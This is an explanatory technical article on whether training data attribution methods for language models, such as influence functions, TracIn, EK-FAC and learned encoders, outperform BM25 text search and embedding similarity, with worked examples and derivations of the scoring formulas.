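# Do training data attribution methods beat text search and embedding similarity?

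## What attribution methods claim and why text search is a test of the claim

Training data attribution scores each example in a machine learning model's training set by how responsible it is for a given output. Researchers use it to find mislabelled data, trace errors to their origin and work out who deserves credit for a text that a model has drawn on. Most methods for language models compute their scores from the trained model's internals, which takes a great deal of computation. Ordinary text search takes far less, needs no access to the model and often finds documents that look just as relevant. So it matters in practice whether attribution scores carry any information that search lacks, and the answer depends a good deal on what "responsible" means.

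Take a language model that completes the prompt "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Which of its training documents are responsible?

A training example is a document or shorter passage on which developers trained the model. The query is the prompt and the output whose origin somebody wants to find, here the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For this query, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Warsaw" after the prompt, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable parameter in the model, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training consists of many small steps against the gradient. Pretraining is general training on a vast corpus, and fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained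 model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

### Support and influence

If a model outputs "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", an encyclopaedia page containing that sentence supports the output, because a document supports an output if it states or entails it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this relation corroborative attribution and allow for several grades of it. A document may contain the exact words, a paraphrase ("Poland's capital city is Warsaw"), or a sentence from which the claim follows ("The Polish parliament sits in the capital, Warsaw"). Support is a relation between two texts, so a travel guide printed last week that makes the same claim supports the output as well as any page in the corpus does, even though no model has trained on it. Worledge and colleagues point out that the set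 of supporting documents would stay the same if a different model produced the same sentence.

Influence is a claim about training. A document influences an output if training without it would change the output. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened under conditions that did not in fact hold. Write D for the full training set, z for one document in it and q for the query. The influence of z on q is then

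influence(z, q) = (loss on q after training on D without z) − (loss on q after training on D)

Suppose the model trained on everything gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90, and a model trained without one particular document gives it 0.60. The losses are about 0.105 and 0.511, so the document has an influence of about 0.41. Removing a document with a positive score would lower the model's confidence in its answer, and removing one with a negative score would raise it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains the sign the same way.

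A definition based on loss can count a source as contributing even when removing it wouldn't change the answer. In the invented example, the loss changes a good deal, but both models would presumably still answer "Warsaw". Worledge and colleagues therefore propose comparing the meanings of the outputs instead. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If a model retrained without some source answered "3,475,000 meters", the source would not count as contributing, because the claim is the same. If it answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source would count. Nearly all existing methods use the loss anyway, because it varies smoothly and a gradient can describe it.

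A training document can support an output without influencing it, or influence it without supporting it. If a corpus already holds thousands of copies of "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", one more copy supports that answer, but a model trained without it would answer just as confidently. The same thing happens in fine-tuning when the pretrained model already completes the prompt correctly, because a fine-tuning document that states the fact then changes almost nothing. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) call this saturation in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*.

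Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, went further and deleted all the copies they could find. They trained small GPT-2-type models and tested them on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, whose two entities occur together at least ten times in the corpus. For each fact a model had learned, they removed every sentence naming both entities, and sentences naming just one of them unless that entity was too common. Then they trained again. Accuracy on the tested facts fell by only 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8%, for a model trained on a general corpus, and by 3.2 points, from 20.5%, for one trained on Wikipedia.

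Those net figures combine losses and gains. The first model had learned roughly 113 facts. Its retrained counterpart missed 52 of them but gained others, partly because deleting a city also removes a plausible wrong answer to questions about other countries. The retrained Wikipedia model missed 261 of the roughly 660 facts the original had learned. Still, both retrained models got more than half of the learned facts right, even with most of the direct evidence removed. Some of those facts may have survived because the filter, which recognised entities from lists of names and aliases, missed some sentences.

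The sentence "Berlin is the capital of Germany" mentions neither Warsaw nor Poland and supports nothing about them, but it may well help a model learn what kind of word completes "The capital of Poland is". If so, it influences the model's answer without supporting it. *TRAK* (2023), the paper that introduced a gradient-based attribution method of the same name, gives the similar example of a model that might correctly call a person from Korea "Korean" after training on "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian". A model trained on both "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt" might also combine them to answer which country has the largest pyramid, though neither sentence answers that question alone.

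Documents of this sort fill the lists that real attribution methods produce. When Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten highest-scoring sentences for facts in their Wikipedia model, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. A few more, between 4% and 9%, applied the right relation to the wrong answer, much as the Berlin sentence does. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, describe a query about a man's native language for which the top-ranked passage says only that he was born in Amsterdam. That does not entail that he spoke Dutch, but it makes Dutch a good guess. (In their vocabulary "attribution" means support alone, which can confuse a reader who comes to their paper from others in the field.)

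Such lists should be used as evidence with care, because the gradient-based scores behind them only estimate influence. Chang and colleagues did not retrain their 8-billion-parameter model without the Amsterdam passage, because retraining at that scale costs too much, so the passage is only a plausible influence.

### How the comparison with search came about

The counterfactual question comes from robust statistics, the study of how far an estimate shifts when a few data points are odd or wrong. Hampel's 1974 work supplied the influence function, and Cook and Weisberg developed it for regression a few years later. It was attractive because it estimates the effect of dropping a data point without refitting the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to deep learning with approximations that made it practical for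 the networks of the time. Comparisons with simple similarity date back at least to that paper, which compared influence with nearest neighbours. The comparison with text search became prominent in 2022, when Akyürek and colleagues gave the name fact tracing to the search for the training examples behind a model's factual claims. They found that the search formula BM25 beat both gradient-based and embedding-based methods on their benchmark of real facts. Results since then have been mixed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the conclusions as conflicting, with BM25 ahead of gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and behind them on others.

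### What a model-free baseline can show

BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. For "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", it returns pages that contain "Warsaw", "Poland" and "capital". It uses nothing from the model except the output, "Warsaw". BM25 would return the same list for any other model that gave the same answer, even one trained on none of those pages, or for a person who typed the sentence into a search box. Its success rate on a task therefore measures how much of the task can be solved by matching words alone.

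An attribution method's score is supposed to reflect what a particular model learned from a particular document, which is a stronger claim than relevance. Suppose such a method places a supporting document in its top ten for 70% of queries, and text search with BM25 also reaches 70%. The method may still be drawing on the model, and it may even be right, if the documents that share wording with an output are the ones the model learned it from. But the test can't distinguish this from a method whose gradients just detect shared words, using more computation than BM25, so the method's claim still needs other evidence.

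Beating BM25 is only limited evidence for an attribution method, because BM25 searches poorly when the wording changes. A convincing method should also beat a separate text encoder, a neural network that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Such an encoder can match paraphrases that BM25 misses, and it too has no access to the studied model. Vectors taken from the studied model's own hidden states are a harder case, because they depend on the model but don't estimate the effect of removing a document.

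In principle, access to the model could show whether a training example helps or hurts a prediction, which similarity alone can't. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and asked which training images helped it with one test image of a 7. Many of the training 7s hurt, because they looked very different to the classifier and made the test image seem less likely to be a 7. Pixel similarity would wrongly count every training 7 as helpful and every training 1 as harmful. Word overlap has a similar problem with the Warsaw query. A page with the sentence "Kraków, not Warsaw, is the capital of Poland" contains every important word of the query, so BM25 would rank it high, but training on it would lower the probability of "Warsaw". A good influence estimate would give that page a negative score.

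Text search is a serious competitor to attribution methods as well as a control, because people already use it to trace model outputs to training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that finds verbatim matches between a model's response and its entire training data of 4.6 trillion tokens, then orders the matching documents by BM25. This takes about 4.5 seconds per response. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimating the influence of 100,000 documents for a single prompt took about an hour on 16 graphics processors, on a model of roughly one billion parameters. Liu and colleagues assume as a heuristic that training text with overlapping wording is likely to be influential, but they warn against treating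 a match as a cause of the output, or even as evidence for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach for the language model Steerling, whose developers judged the influence calculation intractable at their scale and use embedding similarity search as a proxy for influence.

Anders and colleagues ranked the same 100,000 documents by BM25, a text search method, and by EK-FAC, an approximation that makes influence functions practical to compute for large models. They compared the top 100 documents from each ranking over 100 queries. For OLMo2-1B, the lists shared 11% of their documents, far more than the roughly 0.1% expected from unrelated rankings, but most of the documents still differed. This doesn't show which list is closer to the counterfactual, because the EK-FAC scores are also estimates.

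### Why losing on support is not the same as failing

Losing to BM25 counts less against an attribution method when the benchmark rewards finding documents that support a fact. A perfect attribution method would retrain the model without each document in turn. If a thousand pages stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, each would score near zero because the other 999 would make up for its absence, and an unusual page about capitals in general might rank first. BM25 would easily beat this method on such a benchmark, even though the method's scores would be correct by the definition of influence.

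*TRAK* draws the same distinction in terms of tasks. Web search or BM25 can find a source that supports a generated text without using the model, but finding the data that caused the model to generate the text requires a method that depends on the model. The paper supports this with a retraining experiment, in which removing the documents that *TRAK* ranked high damaged the model's answers more than removing the annotated evidence did. Akyürek and colleagues took their own result as a sign that attribution methods had room to improve, and explicitly not as proof that BM25 is optimal for fact tracing.

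This defence has a limit, because it could excuse any method that does badly, including a random ranking, which also loses to BM25. A method that loses on support needs separate evidence, from retraining or something close to it, that its top-ranked documents change what the model does. Influence alone is also not much use for some purposes. Worledge and colleagues give the example of someone looking for the misleading sources behind a false answer. That person needs to know which of the influential documents contain the falsehood, so a list of pages that move the loss for unrelated reasons is little help.

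## How BM25 and embedding similarity score a training document

BM25 works through the query one word at a time and adds up the points that a document earns for each. Anders and colleagues use the version of the formula from Lucene, an open-source search library:

score(q, d) = sum over the words t in q of: c(t, q) × IDF(t) × f(t, d) / (f(t, d) + k1 × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5))

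The term frequency f(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in the document d, and c(t, q) is the number of times it occurs in the query q. The inverse document frequency, IDF(t), measures how rare the word is. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n(t) is the number that contain t. The length of the document in words is |d|, and L is the average length across the collection. The user chooses the settings k1 and b. Search software commonly defaults to 1.2 or 1.5 for k1 and 0.75 for b.

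The fraction can't exceed 1, so each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With k1 = 1.2, a document of average length gets 0.45 for one mention of a word and 0.89 for ten. A higher k1 makes repetition count for more, and at k1 = 0 only the first mention counts. The setting b controls the correction for document length, from none at b = 0 to full at b = 1. The correction is meant to offset the extra words of every kind that a long document will contain by chance.

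### The Warsaw query with numbers

Take the query "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and three invented documents:

- A: "Warsaw is the capital of Poland."
- B: "The capital of Germany is Berlin."
- C: "The Polish seat of government is the city where Chopin grew up."

Document A states the fact. Document B is a lexical distractor, meaning it is worded like the query but contains no evidence for the answer. Document C never names the city, but a reader who knows that Chopin grew up in Warsaw can infer the fact from it.

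Suppose the collection holds 1,000 sentences with an average length of 12 words. "Warsaw" occurs in 10 of them, so the formula gives it an IDF of 4.56. The IDF is 3.89 for "Poland" (20 sentences), 2.99 for "capital" (50), 0.36 for "is" (700), 0.22 for "of" (800) and 0.11 for "the" (900). A and B have six words each, half the average. With k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, their length term is 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.75, so each matching word adds 1/1.75, or 57%, of its IDF to the score. C has the average length, so a matching word that appears once there adds 45% of its IDF.

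| Document | "Warsaw" | "Poland" | "capital" | "the", "of", "is" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, states the fact | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| B, copies the wording | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| C, paraphrases the fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A scores by far the highest because it contains the two rarest words in the query. B scores higher than C, even though C is evidence for the answer and B is not. C shares only the words "the", "of" and "is" with the query, and BM25 treats "Polish" and "Poland" as unrelated.

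The length correction can also rank good evidence below a distractor. For example, a 120-word article might mention "Warsaw", "Poland" and "capital" once each. At ten times the average length, those three words add only about 1.1 points together, and the common words can add at most 0.7, so the article would rank below the sentence about Berlin. With b = 0 it would score more than 5 points and rank well above it. Akyürek and colleagues used BM25+, a variant designed to keep long documents from losing nearly all the credit for a match. Anders and colleagues cut every training document to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), which also keeps lengths from differing much.

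### TF-IDF and exact matching

TF-IDF is a simpler method related to BM25. It turns each text into a list of word counts, multiplies each count by the word's IDF, and scores two texts by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. In its plain form, it doesn't cap the effect of repetition, so ten mentions of a word count ten times as much as one.

Exact n-gram matching finds runs of n consecutive words that a document shares with the query. Document A shares the four-word run "the capital of Poland", B shares "the capital of", and C shares no two words in a row. Unlike BM25, this method depends on word order, and a small change in wording can break a match. OLMoTrace finds its candidate documents this way.

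A baseline with BM25 in its name may not apply the formula directly to the query and document. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, use BM25 to score each text against every training document, then compare texts by their vectors of scores. Two texts count as similar if they resemble the same training documents, even if they have few words in common. This is a reasonable measure, but it could rank the three Warsaw documents differently from ordinary BM25.

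### From text to vector to cosine

Embedding similarity compares texts as vectors. A neural network splits a text into tokens and gives each one a list of numbers. The network's layers then update these numbers again and again, so that they come to reflect the surrounding words as well. A pooling step combines the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text. The same network does this for the query and for every training document. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the query's vector u and the document's vector v:

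cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, few of which have a simple meaning. But suppose an encoder produced only two, the first measuring how much a text is about Poland and the second how much it is about capital cities. It might give the query the vector (4, 3), document A (8, 6), document B (0, 5) and document C (12, 5). The cosines with the query are then 1.00 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.97 for C, so the paraphrase, C, now scores well above the distractor, B. A real encoder might do worse, because B differs from the query only in its two names and many encoders would give the two sentences similar vectors.

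Some researchers leave out the division by length and rank by the inner product alone, as Schoenegger and Roth do for nearly all the methods they compare. In the example, A then scores 50, B 15 and C 63. C moves ahead of A only because its vector is longer.

### Separate encoders and RepSim

Like BM25, separate text encoders such as SBERT, BGE, Contriever and GTE do not use the model under study, but they do bring knowledge from their own training data. An encoder may rank document C high because it has learned that Chopin is connected to Warsaw. Its success on a benchmark therefore shows how well a method can do with only the texts and some general knowledge.

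RepSim takes its vectors from the model being studied. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each token. Schoenegger and Roth define a text's RepSim vector as the final layer's hidden state at the last non-padding token, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses the same definition. Under RepSim, two models that gave the same answer to the same prompt could still produce different rankings.

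RepSim does not estimate influence. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that methods of this kind assume that training examples close to a test input are likely to have influenced the prediction.

The definition also fixes two choices, the layer and the token, and each could change the ranking.

The first layer of a language model mostly records which words are present, without the influence of the surrounding text, so similarity at that layer is close to a softer form of word matching. The model uses the final layer to predict the next token, so the hidden states there may reflect what comes next more than what the text is about. Akyürek and colleagues averaged hidden states over tokens in mT5 and compared many layers and combinations of layers. The first, the embedding layer, worked best. They concluded that much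 of the success of such methods comes from lexical similarity, so a score computed from a model's hidden states can still mostly measure shared words.

Most current language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. This is the usual reason for choosing it. But if a web page ends with "Share this article", the vector may reflect that ending more than the page's subject. The choice of token also affects the query. At the end of "The capital of Poland is", the model is about to produce "Warsaw", whereas at the end of "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", it is about to produce whatever follows, perhaps a full stop or a remark about the city's history.

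Mean pooling avoids this by averaging over all tokens, but it dilutes short passages. A ten-token sentence about Warsaw contributes only one thirtieth of the average in a 300-token document. Splitting the document into chunks and keeping the best chunk's score would help. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) does this in SteerFuse, a method that compares each chunk's averaged hidden states with the model's output weights for the words of the answer. SteerFuse then mixes the result with SBERT similarity, because the hidden-state score alone is noisy.

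Schoenegger and Roth also test mean pooling and a vector that summarises the model's attention patterns, the weights that set how much each token draws on the others. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports weak results for RepSim throughout its main tests and concludes that final representations alone lack useful attribution signals. It tested only the last token of the final layer, so that conclusion may not hold for an averaged vector or an earlier layer.

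### Encoders trained to predict attribution

An ordinary encoder learns which texts are related. Sun and colleagues instead trained an encoder, AirRep, to predict which training data would help a model with a given example.

They started with GTE-Small, a text encoder with 30 million parameters. To create training data for the encoder, they set aside 10,000 test examples and 100,000 training examples from a large collection of instructions or conversations. They drew 100 random subsets of 1,000 training examples each, fine-tuned a small language model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) on each subset, and recorded each fine-tuned model's loss on every test example. They repeated this whole process 100 times, producing 10,000 fine-tuned models, one per subset.

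AirRep then learned to put the subsets in the right order. For a test example x, let r1 and r2 stand for how well the models trained on subsets 1 and 2 did on x, on a scale where higher is better, and let f1 and f2 be AirRep's scores for the two subsets. If r1 is greater than r2, the pair adds this to AirRep's own training loss:

−w × ln σ(f1 − f2)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the loss is small when AirRep scores the better subset well above the worse one. The weight w grows with the gap between r1 and r2, up to a cap. It is zero for gaps below 0.1, because gaps that small may come from randomness in fine-tuning.

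Most methods score a group of training examples by adding up their individual scores. AirRep gives greater weight to examples whose inner product with x has a large absolute value, because Sun and colleagues observed that each test example depends on only a few training points.

AirRep uses only text at query time, as BM25 and SBERT do, but it was trained on the results of actual fine-tuning runs, which gradient-based methods try to estimate. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, AirRep did better on average than the gradient-based methods, which is good evidence that a small encoder can learn to predict influence. The right test of whether plain text similarity can predict influence is GTE-Small before this training, not AirRep. The training labels also all came from one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, so when someone applies AirRep to a different model, its scores are useful only to the extent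 that the two models learn alike.

ScoringModel, the main method in *DataDignity*, is trained on a different kind of label. Li and colleagues generated 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about things that don't exist, further trained nine language models on them, and asked the models questions about the articles, so they knew which article supported each correct answer. ScoringModel takes features of a response and of a document, passes both through the same small network, and compares the outputs by cosine similarity. The features are averaged hidden states from the studied model, an SBERT embedding of the text, or both, whichever works best in validation.

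Its training objective, InfoNCE, rewards it for picking out the right document D+ for a response r from a set of wrong ones:

loss = −ln( exp(s(r, D+)) / (exp(s(r, D+)) + sum of exp(s(r, D)) over the wrong documents D) )

The score s is the cosine divided by 0.05, which magnifies small differences. If the right document has a cosine of 0.80 and a single wrong one has 0.70, their scores are 16 and 14, and the right document gets 88% of the total once the scores are exponentiated. Some wrong documents are unrelated, and others are close matches from an ordinary text search. The hardest are "anti-documents", copies of an article that keep its topic and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts that answer the question. An anti-document for the Warsaw query would be a page about Poland and its capital that omits the capital's name.

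Li and colleagues report that ScoringModel usually found the source more often than the best of their untrained baselines. Unlike those baselines, it was trained on thousands of examples with known sources, though the test articles were outside its training set. The labels also record whether an article supports an answer, and no one retrained a model without an article to see whether the answer changed. Li and colleagues warn against interpreting a high rank as causal.

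### Access and cost

| Scorer | Uses text | Uses the studied model's hidden states | Uses gradients | Work for each new query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, TF-IDF | Yes | No | No | Look up the query's words in an index |
| Separate text encoder | Yes | No | No | One pass through the encoder, one cosine per document |
| RepSim | Yes | Yes | No | One pass through the studied model, one cosine per document |
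| AirRep | Yes | No | No | One pass through a small encoder, one inner product per document |
| ScoringModel | Yes | Optional | No | One pass through the studied model, a text encoder or both, then one cosine per document |
| Gradient-based methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | A forward and a backward pass through the studied model, then a comparison with each document's gradient |

The last column leaves out preparation, which can take far more compute than the queries. One BM25 index works for any number of models, but RepSim has to process the whole corpus again for each new model. AirRep needs its 10,000 fine-tuning runs before it can score any documents, although Sun and colleagues argue that its speed makes up for this over enough queries.

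Gradients take a lot of computation and storage. Akyürek and colleagues spent about 15 minutes per query on TracIn, a gradient-based method, to score only a few hundred candidate examples. Newer methods compress the gradients and store them, so each query needs only a quick comparison. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the largest version of LoGra, one of these newer methods, still stores 18,432 numbers for each training example, compared with 896 for hidden states from the same model and 384 for AirRep's vectors.

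### What makes a baseline weak or strong

Results for BM25 and embedding similarity depend on details that often appear only in a paper's appendix. The most important is probably what the query contains. With "Warsaw" in the query, document A scores 6.9 points and the false sentence "Kraków is the capital of Poland" scores 4.3. If the query contained only the prompt, "The capital of Poland is", both would score 4.3. Akyürek et al. and Anders et al. both include the model's output in the query.

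Using the output alone can hurt retrieval just as much. Li and colleagues tested a small SBERT encoder on answers from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. For plain questions, the encoder placed a correct source in its top ten 7.3% of the time when the query was only the answer, and 70.9% of the time when the query also included the question. The effect reversed when they disguised the questions by swapping many of the words for unrelated ones: the answer alone reached 59.2%, and adding the question cut this to 18.3%.

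The same choice arises for the training examples. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a language model to name the dataset behind its own responses and uses BM25 as a baseline. The baseline indexes only the target outputs of the training examples, so words in the training prompts can't produce a match.

Stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of", make little difference to BM25 scores when the query is short. They account for 0.4 of document A's 6.9 points. They matter more when the query is a long response, because the formula multiplies each word's score by its count in the query. If a response contains "the" twenty times, a single "the" in document A adds 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 for "capital".

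Stopwords distort simpler overlap measures more. Jaccard similarity, for example, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. B scores 0.5 against the Warsaw query with stopwords and 0.2 without them. How the software splits text into words seems to matter less, since Anders and colleagues tried several ways and got similar results. Akyürek and colleagues split at spaces and left every BM25 setting at its default, so their attribution methods lost to an untuned baseline.

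The choice of encoder can matter as much as the choice between encoders and word matching. Li and colleagues compared encoders on plain questions to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, using the question and answer together. A correct source appeared in the top ten 77.1% of the time with the small SBERT encoder, 43.4% with BGE and 30.4% with Contriever. For Llama-2-7B, BGE beat SBERT by 38.2% to 33.7%. A paper that tests only one encoder could therefore make embedding similarity look much better or worse than it is.

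None of Li and colleagues' eleven baselines is BM25. The only one that matches words directly is MinHash, a fast approximation to Jaccard similarity, and it never scored above 0.5%. Jaccard similarity suits texts of similar length. A six-word answer that occurs in full in an article with 300 different words scores 0.02, because the article's other 294 words lower the score. BM25 penalizes words outside the query only through its length correction, so MinHash's failure is weak evidence of how well BM25 would have done on the same questions.

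## How gradient-based methods score a training document

An influence function estimates how removing a document would affect a model without retraining it. It calculates how fast the trained parameters change when the document's weight in training changes by a tiny amount, then extends that rate to a full deletion. Most gradient-based methods use the resulting formula with one part simplified or left out.

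### Deriving the influence function

Write θ for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on a document z, and R(θ) for the average loss over all N training documents. Assume that training has found the parameters θ* at which R is lowest. Now give one document a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimises

R(θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

The minimum moves from θ* to θ* + Δ. The gradient is zero at any minimum, so at the new one

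∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε × ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, ∇R(θ* + Δ) is approximately ∇R(θ*) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The term ∇R(θ*) is zero because θ* was a minimum. Writing g(z) for the document's gradient at θ* and ignoring products of two small quantities leaves HΔ + ε × g(z) = 0, so

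Δ = −ε × H⁻¹ g(z)

Each document has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. The parameters then shift by H⁻¹ g(z) / N. To find the change in the query's loss, take the inner product of this shift with the query's gradient, g(q):

influence(z, q) ≈ (1/N) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A positive score means removing the document would raise the query's loss. Koh and Liang write the formula with a minus sign because they measure the effect of adding weight to the document. Most methods drop the 1/N, which is the same for every document.

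A model with a single parameter shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose the model has to predict each of 100 numbers with one value θ, and its loss is half the squared error. The best θ is the average of the numbers, say 3. One of the numbers is 13, so its gradient is 3 − 13 = −10, and the second derivative is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 13 will shift θ by −0.100. The actual shift is −0.101, because the average of the other 99 numbers is 2.899. If the query is the number 2, the predicted change in its loss is −0.100 and the actual change is −0.096, so the 13 was harmful to this query because removing it lowers the loss.

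In the full formula, g(z) is the change that one training step on the document would make to the parameters, apart from its sign and size. A document that the model already predicts perfectly has zero gradient and therefore no influence. The query gradient g(q) shows which parameters matter to the query. The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other training data. Where the loss curves steeply, the other documents keep the parameters from moving much when one document is removed. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

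Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the query gradient is (1, 1). A document with gradient (3, 0) has an inner product of 3 with the query, and one with gradient (1, 1) has an inner product of 2. Dividing each coordinate by its curvature changes these scores to 0.3 and 10.1, which reverses the order. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to choose data for steering a model's activations, describes the same effect for concepts, where the correction favours influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

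In Koh and Liang's classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, including the inverse Hessian in the scores revealed harmful 7s that both pixel similarity and the scores without it had missed.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes θ* is a true minimum and H is positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets both conditions, but neural networks usually meet neither.

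Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so ∇R(θ*) is not zero. Large networks also have many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well, so the loss has zero curvature in some directions and H has no inverse. In other directions the loss may curve downward, and dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign of a document's estimated effect.

The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the average over the training data of JᵀCJ, where J describes how the model's outputs change with its parameters and C describes how the loss curves as a function of those outputs. This treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. With the cross-entropy loss that language models use, −ln p, G never has negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so inverting the matrix means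 dividing by λ instead of zero in a flat direction.

### What the repaired formula estimates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that these repairs change the quantity that the formula estimates. It no longer approximates a model retrained without the document. It approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the parameters θ that minimise

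(1/N) × (sum over training examples of Dᵢ) − (1/N) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × |θ − θs|²

The vector θs holds the finished model's parameters, whether or not training had converged. Dᵢ measures how far the new model's predictions on training example i have moved from the finished model's. With cross-entropy, minimising the Dᵢ terms amounts to training on the same inputs with the finished model's probabilities as the targets. The middle term pushes up the loss on z, and the last term keeps the parameters close to θs. Minimising the whole objective is like making the finished model forget one document while changing everything else as little as possible, which is different from training a model that never saw the document.

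Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Retraining from a random start may reach a different solution from the one near θs. Damping keeps the parameters near their old values, but retraining does not. If the original run stopped early, further training also improves the fit to all the other data, regardless of z. Only the remaining two parts are errors, one from the linear approximation and one from computing H⁻¹g imprecisely. These errors were much smaller than the other three parts for most of the networks tested. In a two-layer language model, stopping early accounted for the largest share of the gap.

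For a small fully connected network trained on images of digits, the influence estimates correlated at −0.55 with the actual changes in test loss after retraining from scratch. The correlation was 0.22 when retraining continued from the finished parameters, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the three correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Bae and colleagues removed only 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, so the correlations with retraining are rough, but those with the PBRF are much higher.

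Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a convolutional network that had not converged. Their test was easier because the network had just 2,616 parameters, retraining started from the already trained parameters, and they checked only the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining, and that the PBRF is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. This defence is reasonable for those tasks, but it helps less when someone wants to know whether a model would have behaved differently if developers had left out certain documents, which is a question about retraining. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues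 (2023) tested their scores against the PBRF and left open how well it captures what happens in training. They expected it to miss large reorganisations inside a network. Bae and colleagues also found that the linear approximation gets sharply worse as more examples are removed, which is a problem because explanations of a model's behaviour often involve many documents.

### Methods that leave out the Hessian

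Grad-Dot, the simplest gradient-based score, is the inner product g(q) · g(z). Grad-Cos divides this product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives their cosine similarity. Both scores implicitly treat the loss as having the same curvature in every direction, so in the two-parameter example Grad-Dot would give the wrong document the higher score.

Grad-Dot also has a meaning of its own. One training step on z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η × g(z), which lowers the query's loss by about η × g(q) · g(z). TracIn adds up these effects over checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training:

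TracIn(z, q) = sum over checkpoints s of: wₛ × gₛ(q) · gₛ(z)

The weight wₛ is the learning rate, multiplied in some versions by the number of steps that the checkpoint represents. A document can get credit for what it contributed early in training, even if its gradient is close to zero by the end. But TracIn does not account for how later steps build on an earlier one or undo it.

Many implementations use only the last layer's gradients to save computation. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that this makes it harder to tell examples apart. In a convolutional classifier, the gradients of different examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. The paper therefore recommends using first-layer gradients. This brings the score closer to word matching, for reasons explained below.

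### Methods that approximate the Hessian

Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹g(q) with an iterative procedure, then take its inner product with each document's gradient. This avoids writing out the Hessian, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. However, the procedure is slow for large models and must be run again for each new query.

EK-FAC uses the network's structure to approximate the inverse of the curvature. It builds on K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its full curvature table would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have 10 million in total. EK-FAC then makes another pass over the data to correct the curvature along each of the main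 directions. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as a standard iterative method and much faster. They applied it to models of up to 52 billion parameters, using only the multilayer perceptron layers. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from the correction and used plain K-FAC.

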